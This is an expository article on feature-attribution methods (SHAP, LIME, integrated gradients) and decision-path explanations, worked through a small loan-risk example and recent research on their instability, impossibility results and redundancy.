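Each approach has a practical drawback, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out. The marginal approach relies on how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and the conditional approach needs a further model of how the features depend on each other. Looking up matching cases instead fails quickly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every one of a person's values is unique in the data, as can happen with exact incomes and balances, all features get equal attributions whatever the model does. Researchers are still looking for good estimators,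 and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries large models pre-trained on tables.

Other methods use the causal relationships between features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the unknown features according to what would happen if someone changed the known ones. A related method counts only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. Both need a causal diagram of the features, which a lender rarely has.

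### Computing the values

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so a model with 16 features has 65,536. For each subset, the marginal approach also runs the model on many filled-in cases. Most software therefore samples the subsets.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any type of model, turns the problem into a regression:

1. Choose subsets of the features to treat as known.
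2. For each subset, fill in the other features from a set of background cases, run the model on each version and average the scores.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts these averages from which features were known. Force it to match the baseline when nothing is known and the actual score when everything is.
4. Read off the coefficients as the attributions.

The regression gives the correct Shapley values only if it weights each subset by n − 1 divided by the product of the number of subsets of that size, the number of known features and the number of unknown ones. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With ten features, a subset of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Software can sample subsets in proportion to these weights, which concentrates the computation on the subsets that most affect the regression.

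For the lender, all six partial subsets have the same weight, and the regression returns 0.258, 0.108 and 0.033. The linear model fits these subsets only approximately. It predicts a risk of 0.658 for somebody known only to have missed a payment, while the true expected risk is 0.60. No three fixed numbers could reproduce all eight expected risks, because the features interact.

Tree models allow an exact shortcut. A leaf is an end point of a tree, and each leaf can be treated as a small model that returns its risk for the applicants who reach it and zero for everyone else. By the linearity rule, the attributions for the whole tree are the sums over its leaves. For the tree that tests M, then D, then J:

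| Leaf | Risk | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.20 | −0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment, high debt | 0.80 | +0.300 | +0.300 | 0 |
| Missed payment, low debt, new job | 0.60 | +0.050 | −0.175 | +0.050 |
| Missed payment, low debt, older job | 0.20 | +0.008 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Total | | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.033 |

Debt is negative in the third row because the applicant's high debt keeps them from reaching that leaf. A feature that the tree does not test on the way to a leaf gets zero for that leaf, so the calculation involves only the few features on the path, even if the model has hundreds. TreeSHAP, the standard algorithm for trees, uses this structure and does not need to sample subsets of features.

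The result is exact only for a given way of filling in unknown features. When a test involves an unknown feature, the original algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the underlying assumption unclear and asked Lundberg, who replied that the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". Janzing and colleagues report that the SHAP package has since switched its tree explainer to the marginal approach.

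### How much SHAP varies between runs

Because of sampling, the same software can explain the same score differently from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They used four public datasets, two of them about credit, and five types of model, ranging from single decision trees to neural networks. For each person in the test data, they held the trained model fixed and ran the explainer five times, each with a different sample of 100 background cases. They then compared all ten pairs of runs.

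The results for a neural network called FT-Transformer, with KernelSHAP and randomly drawn background cases, varied widely between the two credit datasets:

| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test data | 198 | 9,000 |
| Pairs of runs with different top features | 4.4% | 42.9% |
| People whose top feature changed at least once in five runs | 8.1% | 67.7% |

Even in the stable dataset, some applicants had unstable explanations. The network gave one German applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and as low as eleventh in another, with attributions from 0.004 to 0.084. This was an extreme case, since the median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs, but it shows that a confident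 prediction can have an unstable explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations of confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain ones.

The attributions themselves usually moved little. When several features have nearly equal attributions, a small change is enough to reorder them, and people who read explanations as ranked lists see only the reordering. Attributions can therefore appear stable when measured by overall distance, even though their ranking has changed.

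A larger background sample makes the top features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs with 100 background cases and in 19% with 1,600. The extra cases require more computation. Even with 100 background cases and 1,024 subsets, each explanation takes about 100,000 runs of the model, and one pass over the 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

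Replacing the random sample with 100 typical cases chosen by clustering removes nearly all the variation but changes the baseline. For a decision tree on the same data, 89% of the resulting explanations had a noticeably different top three from an explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples.

The study does not fully separate the two sources of sampling, because the software's seed did not control which subsets it drew. But Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, and so 1,024 subsets, few enough for the software to use them all. The variation there probably comes from the background cases. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs, which seems the minimum a lender should do before giving an applicant a list of main reasons.

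### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is slightly older than SHAP and approximates the model near one case. Its inputs are the case, a model it can run repeatedly, a way to alter the case, and a rule for weighting the altered versions. As Lundberg and Lee describe it, LIME first turns the case into a set of on/off switches, such as whether a word is present in a text or whether a patch of an image keeps its original pixels. It samples many combinations of switches, runs the model on each altered version, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model to the scores, usually with a penalty that keeps the number of features small. The output is one coefficient per switch, which estimates that feature's effect near the case.

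For the refused applicant, this example uses all eight combinations of the switches, each of which changes a "yes" to a "no", and leaves out the penalty. If each change halves a version's weight, the coefficients are 0.489 for M, 0.222 for D and 0.089 for J. If each change cuts it to a tenth, they become 0.579, 0.215 and 0.033. The share credited to the new job falls by more than half, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. A narrower neighbourhood consists mostly of people with high debt, for whom time in the job doesn't matter.

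LIME's linear model doesn't have to match the score it explains. With the wider neighbourhood, it predicts 0.793 for the applicant, whose actual score is 0.80. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's weights, which its developers chose by rule of thumb, violate the requirement to match the score, the consistency rule, or both. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with weights that satisfy both.

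### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a method for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, such as most neural networks. Its inputs are the model f, the case x and a single baseline case x′. The procedure moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, changing all the features together, and measures at each point how steeply the score rises with each feature. In the formula, α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case:

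IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Integrated gradients gives each feature a number by multiplying the average slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case by the feature's total change. These numbers add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the case's score. An attribution could follow any path between the two, but Janzing and colleagues summarise a formal result showing that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. The method doesn't work for trees, whose scores jump at each test and have no useful slope in between.

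To apply the method to the lender, suppose a neural network computes the risk as 0.2 + 0.6 × M × D + 0.4 × M × J × (1 − D), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This reproduces all eight rows of the table. The baseline is an applicant with none of the three conditions. At a point α on the line, all three inputs equal α, and the slope for J is 0.4 × α × (1 − α). The average slope along the line is 0.067, which is J's attribution. The attributions for M and D are 0.367 and 0.167. All three equal the Shapley values for the same baseline here because the formula only multiplies features together.

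A second network could use M² where the first uses M. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so every applicant would get the same score from both networks. But the attributions would change to 0.467, 0.100 and 0.033. The difference comes entirely from values of M between 0 and 1, such as a half-missed payment, which no applicant has.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrate the problem using a two-input function with a single bump. They moved the bump around a circle centred on the baseline and recorded the attribution at one fixed point. The bump was always far from that point, yet the attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. SHAP also follows paths from the baseline to the case, but it reveals one feature at a time in sudden steps. Murphy and Shrestha's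 method averages the model's output over a wide region that gradually narrows around the case, which weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### Guarantees for linear and additive models

For some models, the methods give simple answers that are easy to check. Suppose the lender used the linear score 0.2 + 0.3M + 0.2D + 0.1J, which also gives the refused applicant 0.80. Multiplying each feature's weight by the feature's distance from its average gives marginal Shapley values of 0.15 for M, 0.10 for D and 0.05 for J. They sum to 0.30, the difference between 0.80 and the average score of 0.50. Lundberg and Lee's formula gives the same attributions but uses the model's constant term, here 0.2, as the starting value instead of the average score. That is correct only if the weighted averages of the features sum to zero.

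If the baseline is an applicant with none of the conditions, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give attributions of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. LIME gives the same values if each switch has one fixed alternative value and the regression has no penalty.

The guarantee extends to additive models, in which the score is a sum of curves, one for each feature. The marginal Shapley value is the height of the feature's curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height. Integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values subtract the height at the baseline instead. No other feature affects the result, so it doesn't depend on the order in which features are added for Shapley values or on the path used for integrated gradients.

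Conditional Shapley values lose this guarantee when features are correlated. Chen and colleagues used a linear model with weights of 1, 2 and 3 and a case in which every feature was one unit above its average. The attributions matched the weights when the features were independent, but not when they were correlated, because the conditional approach divided the credit among them. For models with interactions, such as the lender's original table, even methods with the same baseline can disagree.

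## What feature attributions leave undetermined

A feature attribution divides up the difference between one applicant's score and a baseline. A large positive attribution for debt, for example, doesn't imply that paying off some of the debt would lower the risk, although readers often make this kind of inference. The inference isn't valid even for the additive models whose attributions are easy to calculate exactly.

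### Opposite models with the same attribution

Suppose the lender replaces its table with a model that uses only one feature, debt as a percentage of income, and that equal numbers of applicants fall at every level from 0 to 100%. Two possible models give these risks, with straight lines between the points:

| Debt (% of income) | Steady model | Humped model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
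| 50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 65 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An applicant with debt at 75% of income has a risk of 0.65 under both models. Both models have an average risk of 0.50, so the Shapley value of debt is +0.15 in each. Integrated gradients also gives both the same attribution, +0.45, if the baseline is an applicant with no debt. But cutting the debt to 65% of income would lower the risk to 0.59 under the steady model and raise it to 0.71 under the humped one, so neither attribution is enough to predict the effect of the cut.

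Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency rule, under which the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

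They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. In the loan example, the user must decide whether a small cut in debt would lower the risk. Sensitivity is the chance of answering "yes" when the risk would fall, and specificity is the chance of answering "no" when it would not. A user who ignores the attribution and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two add up to 100% at any guessing rate.

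In the worst case, a user who relies on a complete and linear attribution can do no better than this. The steady and humped models have the same attribution, so any rule for reading it must give the same answer for both, and any accuracy it gains on one model it loses on the other. Changing a model's slope near the applicant and then adjusting its scores elsewhere to restore the original attribution produces such a pair. The humped model's scores are lower than the steady one's at 25% and higher at 50%, which keeps the average at 0.50.

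This result shows that such pairs are possible, but it doesn't show how often training produces them. The lender could also rule out the humped model by requiring that the risk never fall as debt rises. But the applicant would then know from that requirement, without an attribution, that cutting the debt could not raise the risk.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task first and then querying the model directly. For the two debt models, a single run at 65% answers the question. A question about many features, or about a neighbourhood of possible changes, requires many runs on sampled cases. The researchers conclude that, once the task is clear, repeated evaluation can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

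A developer or an auditor can query the lender's model, but a refused applicant usually cannot and depends on what the lender chooses to send.

### When an explanation carries information

The theorem leaves out methods that aren't complete, such as a plain gradient, which gives the slope of the score for each feature at the applicant's values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cover these too. (The paper apparently has a newer title, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) Their approach is to measure how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be:

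1. Start with every function that the model could be, given what the user already knows. The user might know, for example, that it is a decision tree with at most three tests on any path.
2. Keep the functions that give this applicant the observed score.
3. Of those, keep the functions that would also produce the observed explanation.
4. Compare the complexity of the sets left after steps 2 and 3.

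The explanation is informative if step 3 leaves a less complex set. Removing a few functions is not enough, because the remaining ones may be just as flexible as before. Günther and colleagues use a standard measure called Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a set of functions F to fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are randomly drawn cases, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since functions in the set may approach the best fit without any of them reaching it.) The complexity is high if, whatever the labels are, some function in the set matches them, and it is zero if only one function is left, because that function stays the same whatever the labels are.

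This requirement differs from faithfulness. An explanation that only repeats the score of 0.80 is perfectly faithful to the model, but it removes nothing at step 3.

Whether an explanation is informative depends heavily on what the user already knows:

| Explanation | What the user knows about the model | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear, with bounded weights | Yes |
| Gradient | Close to linear, with tiny wiggles allowed | No |
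| Gradient | Smooth enough to have a slope everywhere | No |
| Gradient | Slopes are bounded | No |
| Gradient | Slopes are bounded and change slowly | Yes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | No |
| SHAP | A sum of trees of any depth, one for each feature | No |
| SHAP | A decision tree of limited depth | Yes |

For a linear model, the score and the slopes at one point determine the whole function. For smooth functions in general, changing the function in a tiny area around the applicant can give it any slope there while leaving it almost unchanged everywhere else. A limit on steepness doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change quickly. The slope must also change slowly before we can use it to infer how the function behaves near the applicant.

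SHAP uses averages over much of the data, and its attributions reveal the model's average score through the efficiency rule. In a tree of limited depth, this average restricts the scores elsewhere because the tree has few leaves to adjust. But a deep tree can have a tiny leaf around each case in any finite sample, with any score, and this has almost no effect on the averages behind the attributions. For sums of trees, SHAP correctly gives the height of each feature's curve relative to its average. But if a curve can jump anywhere, its height at one value does not limit its height at the next.

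Correlated features can make attributions even less informative. Günther and colleagues show that marginal SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, provided applicants occur in every cell. It is no longer informative when two features are always equal and the functions have an average of zero. All the data then lies on the diagonal, so one can set the scores in the empty cells to produce the required attributions without changing any real applicant's score.

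Even an informative explanation may leave much of the model undetermined. The lender's original table has eight risks. The refused applicant knows one of them, 0.80, and the three attributions provide three equations for the other seven. Many tables satisfy all three equations. One starts at 0.40 and adds 0.258 for a missed payment, 0.108 for high debt and 0.033 for a new job, subtracting each amount instead if the condition is absent. It gives the refused applicant the same score and attributions. If the applicant then pays off the debt and stays in the job for a year, the original table gives a risk of 0.20 and the lender grants the loan, but the alternative gives 0.52 and the lender refuses again.

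A developer can restore information by certifying that the model is simple, for example that it is a shallow tree, or by accompanying the explanation with a guarantee that covers a whole neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call an explanation locally stable if, for any two points within a radius r of the applicant, the explanations differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. With this guarantee, gradients become informative even if the user otherwise knows only that the slopes are bounded. In the humped model, the slope is constant from 50% to 100%. If the lender certified this, the applicant would know that cutting the debt from 75% to 50% would steadily raise the risk. Rules that guarantee the same decision throughout a region are informative for a similar reason.

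A local explanation is meant to account for one decision, but Günther and colleagues argue that a method should be judged by what its explanations reveal about the model at other points, because every common method examines such points to produce its explanation. This seems right for SHAP, because a contribution relative to the average applicant is partly a claim about other applicants. It is less convincing as a reason to call the attributions meaningless. Günther and colleagues' measure detects only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much. The negative results also concern very large classes of functions, and a trained model may be much simpler than its class allows. For example, some accurate image classifiers have slopes that change slowly. But an applicant or auditor usually has no evidence that a model is simple unless the developer provides it.

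### A deciding feature with a score of zero

Other critics use models small enough to read in full. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a decision tree with three features. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, giving twelve combinations. When feature 1 is 1, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is 7 for one combination of the other features, 4 for another and 0 for the remaining four.

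The case to explain has feature 1 = 1, feature 2 = 1 and feature 3 = 2, so its output is 1. Feature 1's value guarantees that output whatever values the other two features take. Yet the Shapley values are 0 for feature 1, 0.083 for feature 2 and −0.5 for feature 3.

As in the loan example, these values come from the expected output for each set of known features:

| Known about the case | Expected output |
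|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.417 |
| Feature 1, with or without the others | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.667 |
| Feature 3 | 0.5 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.5 |

Learning feature 1 always brings the expected output to 1, but it starts above 1 in some orders and below 1 in others:

| Known before feature 1 | Change in expected output | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.417 | 1/3 | −0.139 |
| Feature 2 | −0.667 | 1/6 | −0.111 |
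| Feature 3 | +0.5 | 1/6 | +0.083 |
| Features 2 and 3 | +0.5 | 1/3 | +0.167 |
| Total | | | 0 |

The increases and decreases cancel exactly. Feature 2 changes the expected output only when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders. It then adds 0.25, so its average contribution is 0.083. Feature 3 lowers the expected output by 0.917 when it comes first (a third of the orders) and by 1.167 when it comes second, after feature 2 (a sixth of the orders), so its average contribution is −0.5.

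An even smaller example shows that the irrelevant feature's score can be any size. In Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), *The Explanation Game*, a model with two yes/no features outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise it outputs 1 − 6α if feature 2 is 0 and 1 + 2α if feature 2 is 1, where α is any nonzero number. When both features are 1, the deciding feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores α. *The Explanation Game* attributes this to the use of expected values in the game, not to Shapley values themselves.

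The tree is imperfect evidence because its outputs are class labels, and the average of labels such as 0, 4 and 7 may not mean anything. Analysts usually apply SHAP to a numerical score. But the two-feature model does have numerical outputs, and Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models for which SHAP has the same problem.

### Corrected scores and their cost

The proposed correction keeps the Shapley formula but no longer uses the expected output as the value of a set of features. Instead, a set has a value of 1 if its features' values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. In the tree, a set guarantees the output exactly when it contains feature 1, so feature 1 scores 1 and features 2 and 3 score 0.

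For the refused loan applicant, the corrected scores depend on which output the features must guarantee:

| | M | D | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, for the risk of 0.80 | +0.258 | +0.108 | +0.033 |
| Corrected, for the risk of 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Corrected, for the refusal | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A missed payment and high debt together guarantee a risk of 0.80, so the new job gets no credit for that figure. A missed payment and a new job together also guarantee the refusal, so the job has the same score as debt in the last row. These scores are easier to interpret than SHAP's for finding which features settled the decision. However, they always add up to 1 and have no direction, so they do not show how many points of risk each feature adds or removes. For a model with a continuous score, someone must also decide how small a change counts as no change.

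Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for computing the corrected scores exactly. A tool called nuSHAP estimates them by sampling, and must check repeatedly whether a set of features guarantees the output. This check is fast for some kinds of model but too slow for complex ones, so for those nuSHAP checks the guarantee only against a sample of the model's behaviour or its training data. A set may then pass even though an unsampled case would break the guarantee.

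With that shortcut, the computing time is modest. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools on ten tabular datasets, using 50 cases from each. nuSHAP averaged 1.5 to 4.5 seconds, while SHAP's averages ranged from a fraction of a second to 28 seconds. On images of handwritten digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds and SHAP took 281.

They also compared the two tools' rankings of the top five features, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the tabular datasets and was 0 for the digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for a range that reaches 0.84, although that figure comes from a dataset of iris flowers with only four features, where some overlap is almost unavoidable. A low overlap shows that the two definitions of importance differ in practice, but doesn't by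 itself show which is better.

### Contribution relative to a baseline

A defender of SHAP can reply that its numbers for the small tree are correct for a different question, which is why this case's output of 1 is 0.417 below the average of 1.417. Feature 3 does lower the expected output sharply, and the three attributions add up to −0.417, a property that corrected scores lack. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* uses SHAP to explain predicted risks during surgery, and describes this property as useful because it keeps the attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output.

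The defence answers the charge that SHAP is simply wrong, but it doesn't justify the usual reading of attributions as measures of importance. Under the dummy rule, a feature that never changes the expected output gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because large effects cancelled out. A user who sees only the final attribution cannot tell these cases apart, and a chart labelled "feature importance" encourages them to assume that any feature with a zero is unimportant.

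Choosing a different baseline doesn't necessarily help. In the two-feature model, a baseline where both features are 0 gives the deciding feature an attribution of 2α and the irrelevant one 4α.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Whether a conclusion needs reassessment depends on how the publication used SHAP. These examples don't undermine results reported as contributions to a difference from the average, but a conclusion that a low-scoring feature played no part in a prediction needs another check. The examples are constructed, so they don't show how often trained models behave this way.

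Readers also commonly take a large attribution as proof that a feature is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists many methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model interpret other features. Suppose the lender's count of missed payments includes some that were the bank's own errors, and a separate column counts those errors. Bank errors are unrelated to default, but a good model would subtract them from the recorded total, so an applicant with many errors would get a large negative attribution for that column. This attribution correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but a reader might conclude from it that bank errors make people more likely to repay.

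### Disagreement between methods

When two methods give different explanations of the same score, the user has no obvious way to choose between them. Different methods tend to give widely different results, according to research cited by Günther and colleagues, including 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues. This is partly because the methods approximate different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simpler function to the model near the case. They differ only in what they count as near and how they measure the error of the fit, so disagreement doesn't prove that one of them has malfunctioned.

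*Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the differences can be by testing 12 attribution methods on neural networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The full dataset held 873,710 ECGs from 192,257 patients. For each of nine diagnostic classes, the researchers trained ten networks on the same data with different random starting weights, then compared the heatmaps that the methods produced for a test set of 1,351 ECGs. The networks were accurate, with an average area under the ROC curve above 0.95 for every class, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

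Methods based on similar mathematics sometimes agreed. Among those that compare the input with a baseline, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were all low. A cardiologist who switched from one family to another could therefore see quite different parts of the heartbeat highlighted for the same network and patient.

Heatmaps from the same method also varied between networks trained for the same diagnosis. For most methods the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. The lowest was 0.29, for Guided GradCAM, and the highest was 0.82, for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Equally accurate networks may rely on different features, so this variation isn't necessarily a fault in the methods. But it is a serious problem for researchers who use heatmaps to discover signs of a disease, because the sign they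 find may be one that only the network from a particular training run relies on.

A dishonest provider can also exploit the range of methods by choosing whichever gives the explanation it prefers. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how outsiders might detect explanations that a provider has manipulated, for example to make a model look harmless.

### Sanity checks

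A simple way to test an attribution method is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, made this test well known for image classifiers. The tester replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and computes the heatmaps again. If the new heatmaps look much the same as the originals, they cannot depend on what the network learned. Arends and colleagues note that studies of image classifiers have found methods that fail this test.

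The test used a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Its layers were randomized one after another, starting from the output end, and each new heatmap was correlated with the original. For every method, the correlation fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the network's accuracy. For most methods, it then converged to nearly zero. It declined more slowly for saliency (a map of plain gradients), SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, and some correlation remained even after the whole network was random.

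The remaining correlation must come from something other than the trained weights, such as the shape of the ECG or the structure of the network. SmoothGrad's high consistency between networks is therefore less impressive, since a method that partly traces the input will produce similar heatmaps for any network.

An attribution method can pass the test and still miss the feature that decides a case. Shapley values for the small tree depend entirely on the tree's outputs and would change if someone scrambled those outputs, but they give the deciding feature zero.

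## Decision paths in trees and rules

A decision path is the list of tests a decision tree ran to reach an output. Anyone with access to the tree can list these tests, so nobody has to estimate how the model reached that output. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, count decision trees and rule lists among the transparent models, whose structure people can inspect directly.

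A tree begins with a single test, called the root. The result determines which branch the case follows to the next test, and so on until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the output. In the tree that tests M, then D, then J, the refused applicant has a missed payment and high debt, and so reaches the leaf with a risk of 0.80. Joining the tests with "and" gives the path "if missed payment and high debt, then risk 0.80".

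This statement is exact and needs no baseline or random sampling. It records the tests the program ran, and it holds for everyone else who passes the same tests. The guarantee covers only the complete path. Without the debt test, "missed payment, so risk 0.80" is wrong for half the people it describes. The guarantee also requires a well-formed tree, in which every possible case follows exactly one path. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) notes that some published trees have dead ends and others have paths that no case could follow.

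A decision path gives ranges for numerical features. For example, one of the trees that Izza and colleagues examine predicts reoffending. Its path for a 25-year-old with two prior offences requires an age of at most 25 and two or three prior offences. These ranges are more informative than the person's own values because they show how far those values could vary without changing the result.

### Rule lists

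A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the program applies the first one whose conditions hold. The loan model can take this form:

1. If the applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, the risk is 0.80.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has missed a payment and has a new job, the risk is 0.60.
3. Otherwise, the risk is 0.20.

Rule 2 is false when read on its own. The refused applicant meets its conditions, a missed payment and a new job, but has a risk of 0.80 because rule 1 applied first. The complete path for rule 2 must therefore include not meeting rule 1. Someone who has missed a payment can only avoid rule 1 by having low debt, so the complete path is a missed payment, a new job and low debt.

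The tenth rule in the list applies only if the first nine fail to match, and a rule with several conditions can fail in several ways. A short rule near the bottom can therefore have a very long path, and a lender that quotes only the matching rule omits most of that path.

Some trees are rule lists written in a different notation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) defines a simple rule list as a tree in which every test has at least one branch that goes straight to a leaf. The tree that tests M, then D, then J has this shape.

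### Two trees for one model

The lender could also put the job test first. Both of these trees give the correct risk for all eight combinations of answers:

```
M-first tree

M?
├─ no:  0.20
└─ yes: D?
        ├─ yes: 0.80
        └─ no:  J?
                ├─ yes: 0.60
                └─ no:  0.20
```

```
J-first tree

J?
├─ yes: M?
│       ├─ no:  0.20
│       └─ yes: D?
│               ├─ yes: 0.80
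│               └─ no:  0.60
└─ no:  M?
        ├─ no:  0.20
        └─ yes: D?
                ├─ yes: 0.80
                └─ no:  0.20
```

The refused applicant's path is M, D in the first tree and J, M, D in the second. Time in the job (J) comes first in the second path, although it was the least important feature by every measure in the earlier comparison of rankings. Even split-based importance, which depends on the order of the tests, is only 0.0025 for J in the second tree, compared with 0.0425 for M and 0.025 for D.

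Most learning procedures would put M at the root, because that split brings the largest immediate improvement. But a lender might choose the second tree because an employment date is easy to check. Each path accurately records what its program did, but the paths differ because of how the lender drew the tree, so a path's length and the order of its tests don't reliably show what mattered.

### Sufficient reasons

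A sufficient reason depends only on the model's outputs, so it is the same for both trees. It is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be dropped without losing the guarantee. For the refused applicant, the possible sets of one or two values are:

| Values held fixed | Risks still possible | Guarantees refusal? | Guarantees 0.80? |
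|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 | no | no |
| D | 0.20, 0.80 | no | no |
| J | 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 | no | no |
| M and D | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| M and J | 0.60, 0.80 | yes | no |
| D and J | 0.20, 0.80 | no | no |

The refusal has two sufficient reasons, M with D and M with J. Only M with D fixes the risk at 0.80.

The second reason matters to the applicant because a missed payment and a new job are enough for a refusal, even without the debt. The path in the M-first tree contains only the missed payment and the debt, so someone who sees only that path could wrongly conclude that paying off the debt would secure the loan.

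Sufficient reasons also determine which changes would reverse a decision. Changing M alone reverses the refusal, as does changing D and J together, but no smaller change does. Every sufficient reason contains at least one feature from each of these sets, since otherwise someone could reverse the decision without changing any feature in the reason. Izza and colleagues use this relationship to derive all the sufficient reasons on a path from the sets of changes.

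They prefer reasons that use only features on the path, because these apply to everyone who follows it. For the M-first tree, this would leave out the reason that involves the new job. A developer documenting the tree may not mind, but the refused applicant would lose the more useful half of the explanation.

### Removing redundant tests

A path always guarantees its output, but it often contains tests that the guarantee doesn't need. Izza and colleagues give a simple procedure for removing them:

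1. Fix the values of the features on the path and leave all other features free.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Walk down the tree. At a test of a free feature, follow every branch, and at any other test, follow only the branch that matches the path.
4. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different decision, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other feature on the path. The features that are still fixed form a sufficient reason.

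If the procedure frees J first in the J-first tree, with M and D fixed, the walk reaches only the two leaves at 0.80, so J stays free. Freeing M or D as well would open a path to a grant, so both stay fixed and the result is M with D. If the procedure frees D first instead, the walk reaches the leaves at 0.80 and 0.60, both refusals, and the result is M with J. Both results are correct, and the applicant receives one or the other depending on an arbitrary order.

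The procedure is fast because it walks the tree at most once for each feature. It doesn't necessarily find the reason with the fewest features, which is a much harder problem (NP-hard).

Two of the four paths in the M-first tree contain a test that the decision doesn't need, as do all six paths in the J-first tree. Every tree for these decisions has at least one such path, because a missed payment leads to refusal if either of two other conditions holds. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that if a model outputs "yes" whenever at least one of m conditions holds, any tree for it has a path of m tests in which the last test alone would have been enough.

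They also measured redundancy in trees that two programs trained on 67 public datasets. IAI (Interpretable AI) is a commercial tool designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of six tests. ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) usually grew deeper trees.

| Average over the datasets | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a redundant feature | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of all possible cases on those paths | 20.1% | 37.7% |
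| Time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 seconds | 0.29 seconds |

The averages combine very different results. On a lending dataset, 73% of the paths in the IAI tree had a redundant feature, compared with only 1% on a dataset of letters. One ITI tree for thyroid disease had a path of length 40 whose sufficient reasons had only five or six features. Some of that reduction may come from repeated tests of the same feature, which are common in ITI trees.

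Programs that search for the best small tree still produce paths with redundant features. In a published tic-tac-toe tree from one such program, one path tests five squares, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction. In the published trees from this program and its successor, between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant features.

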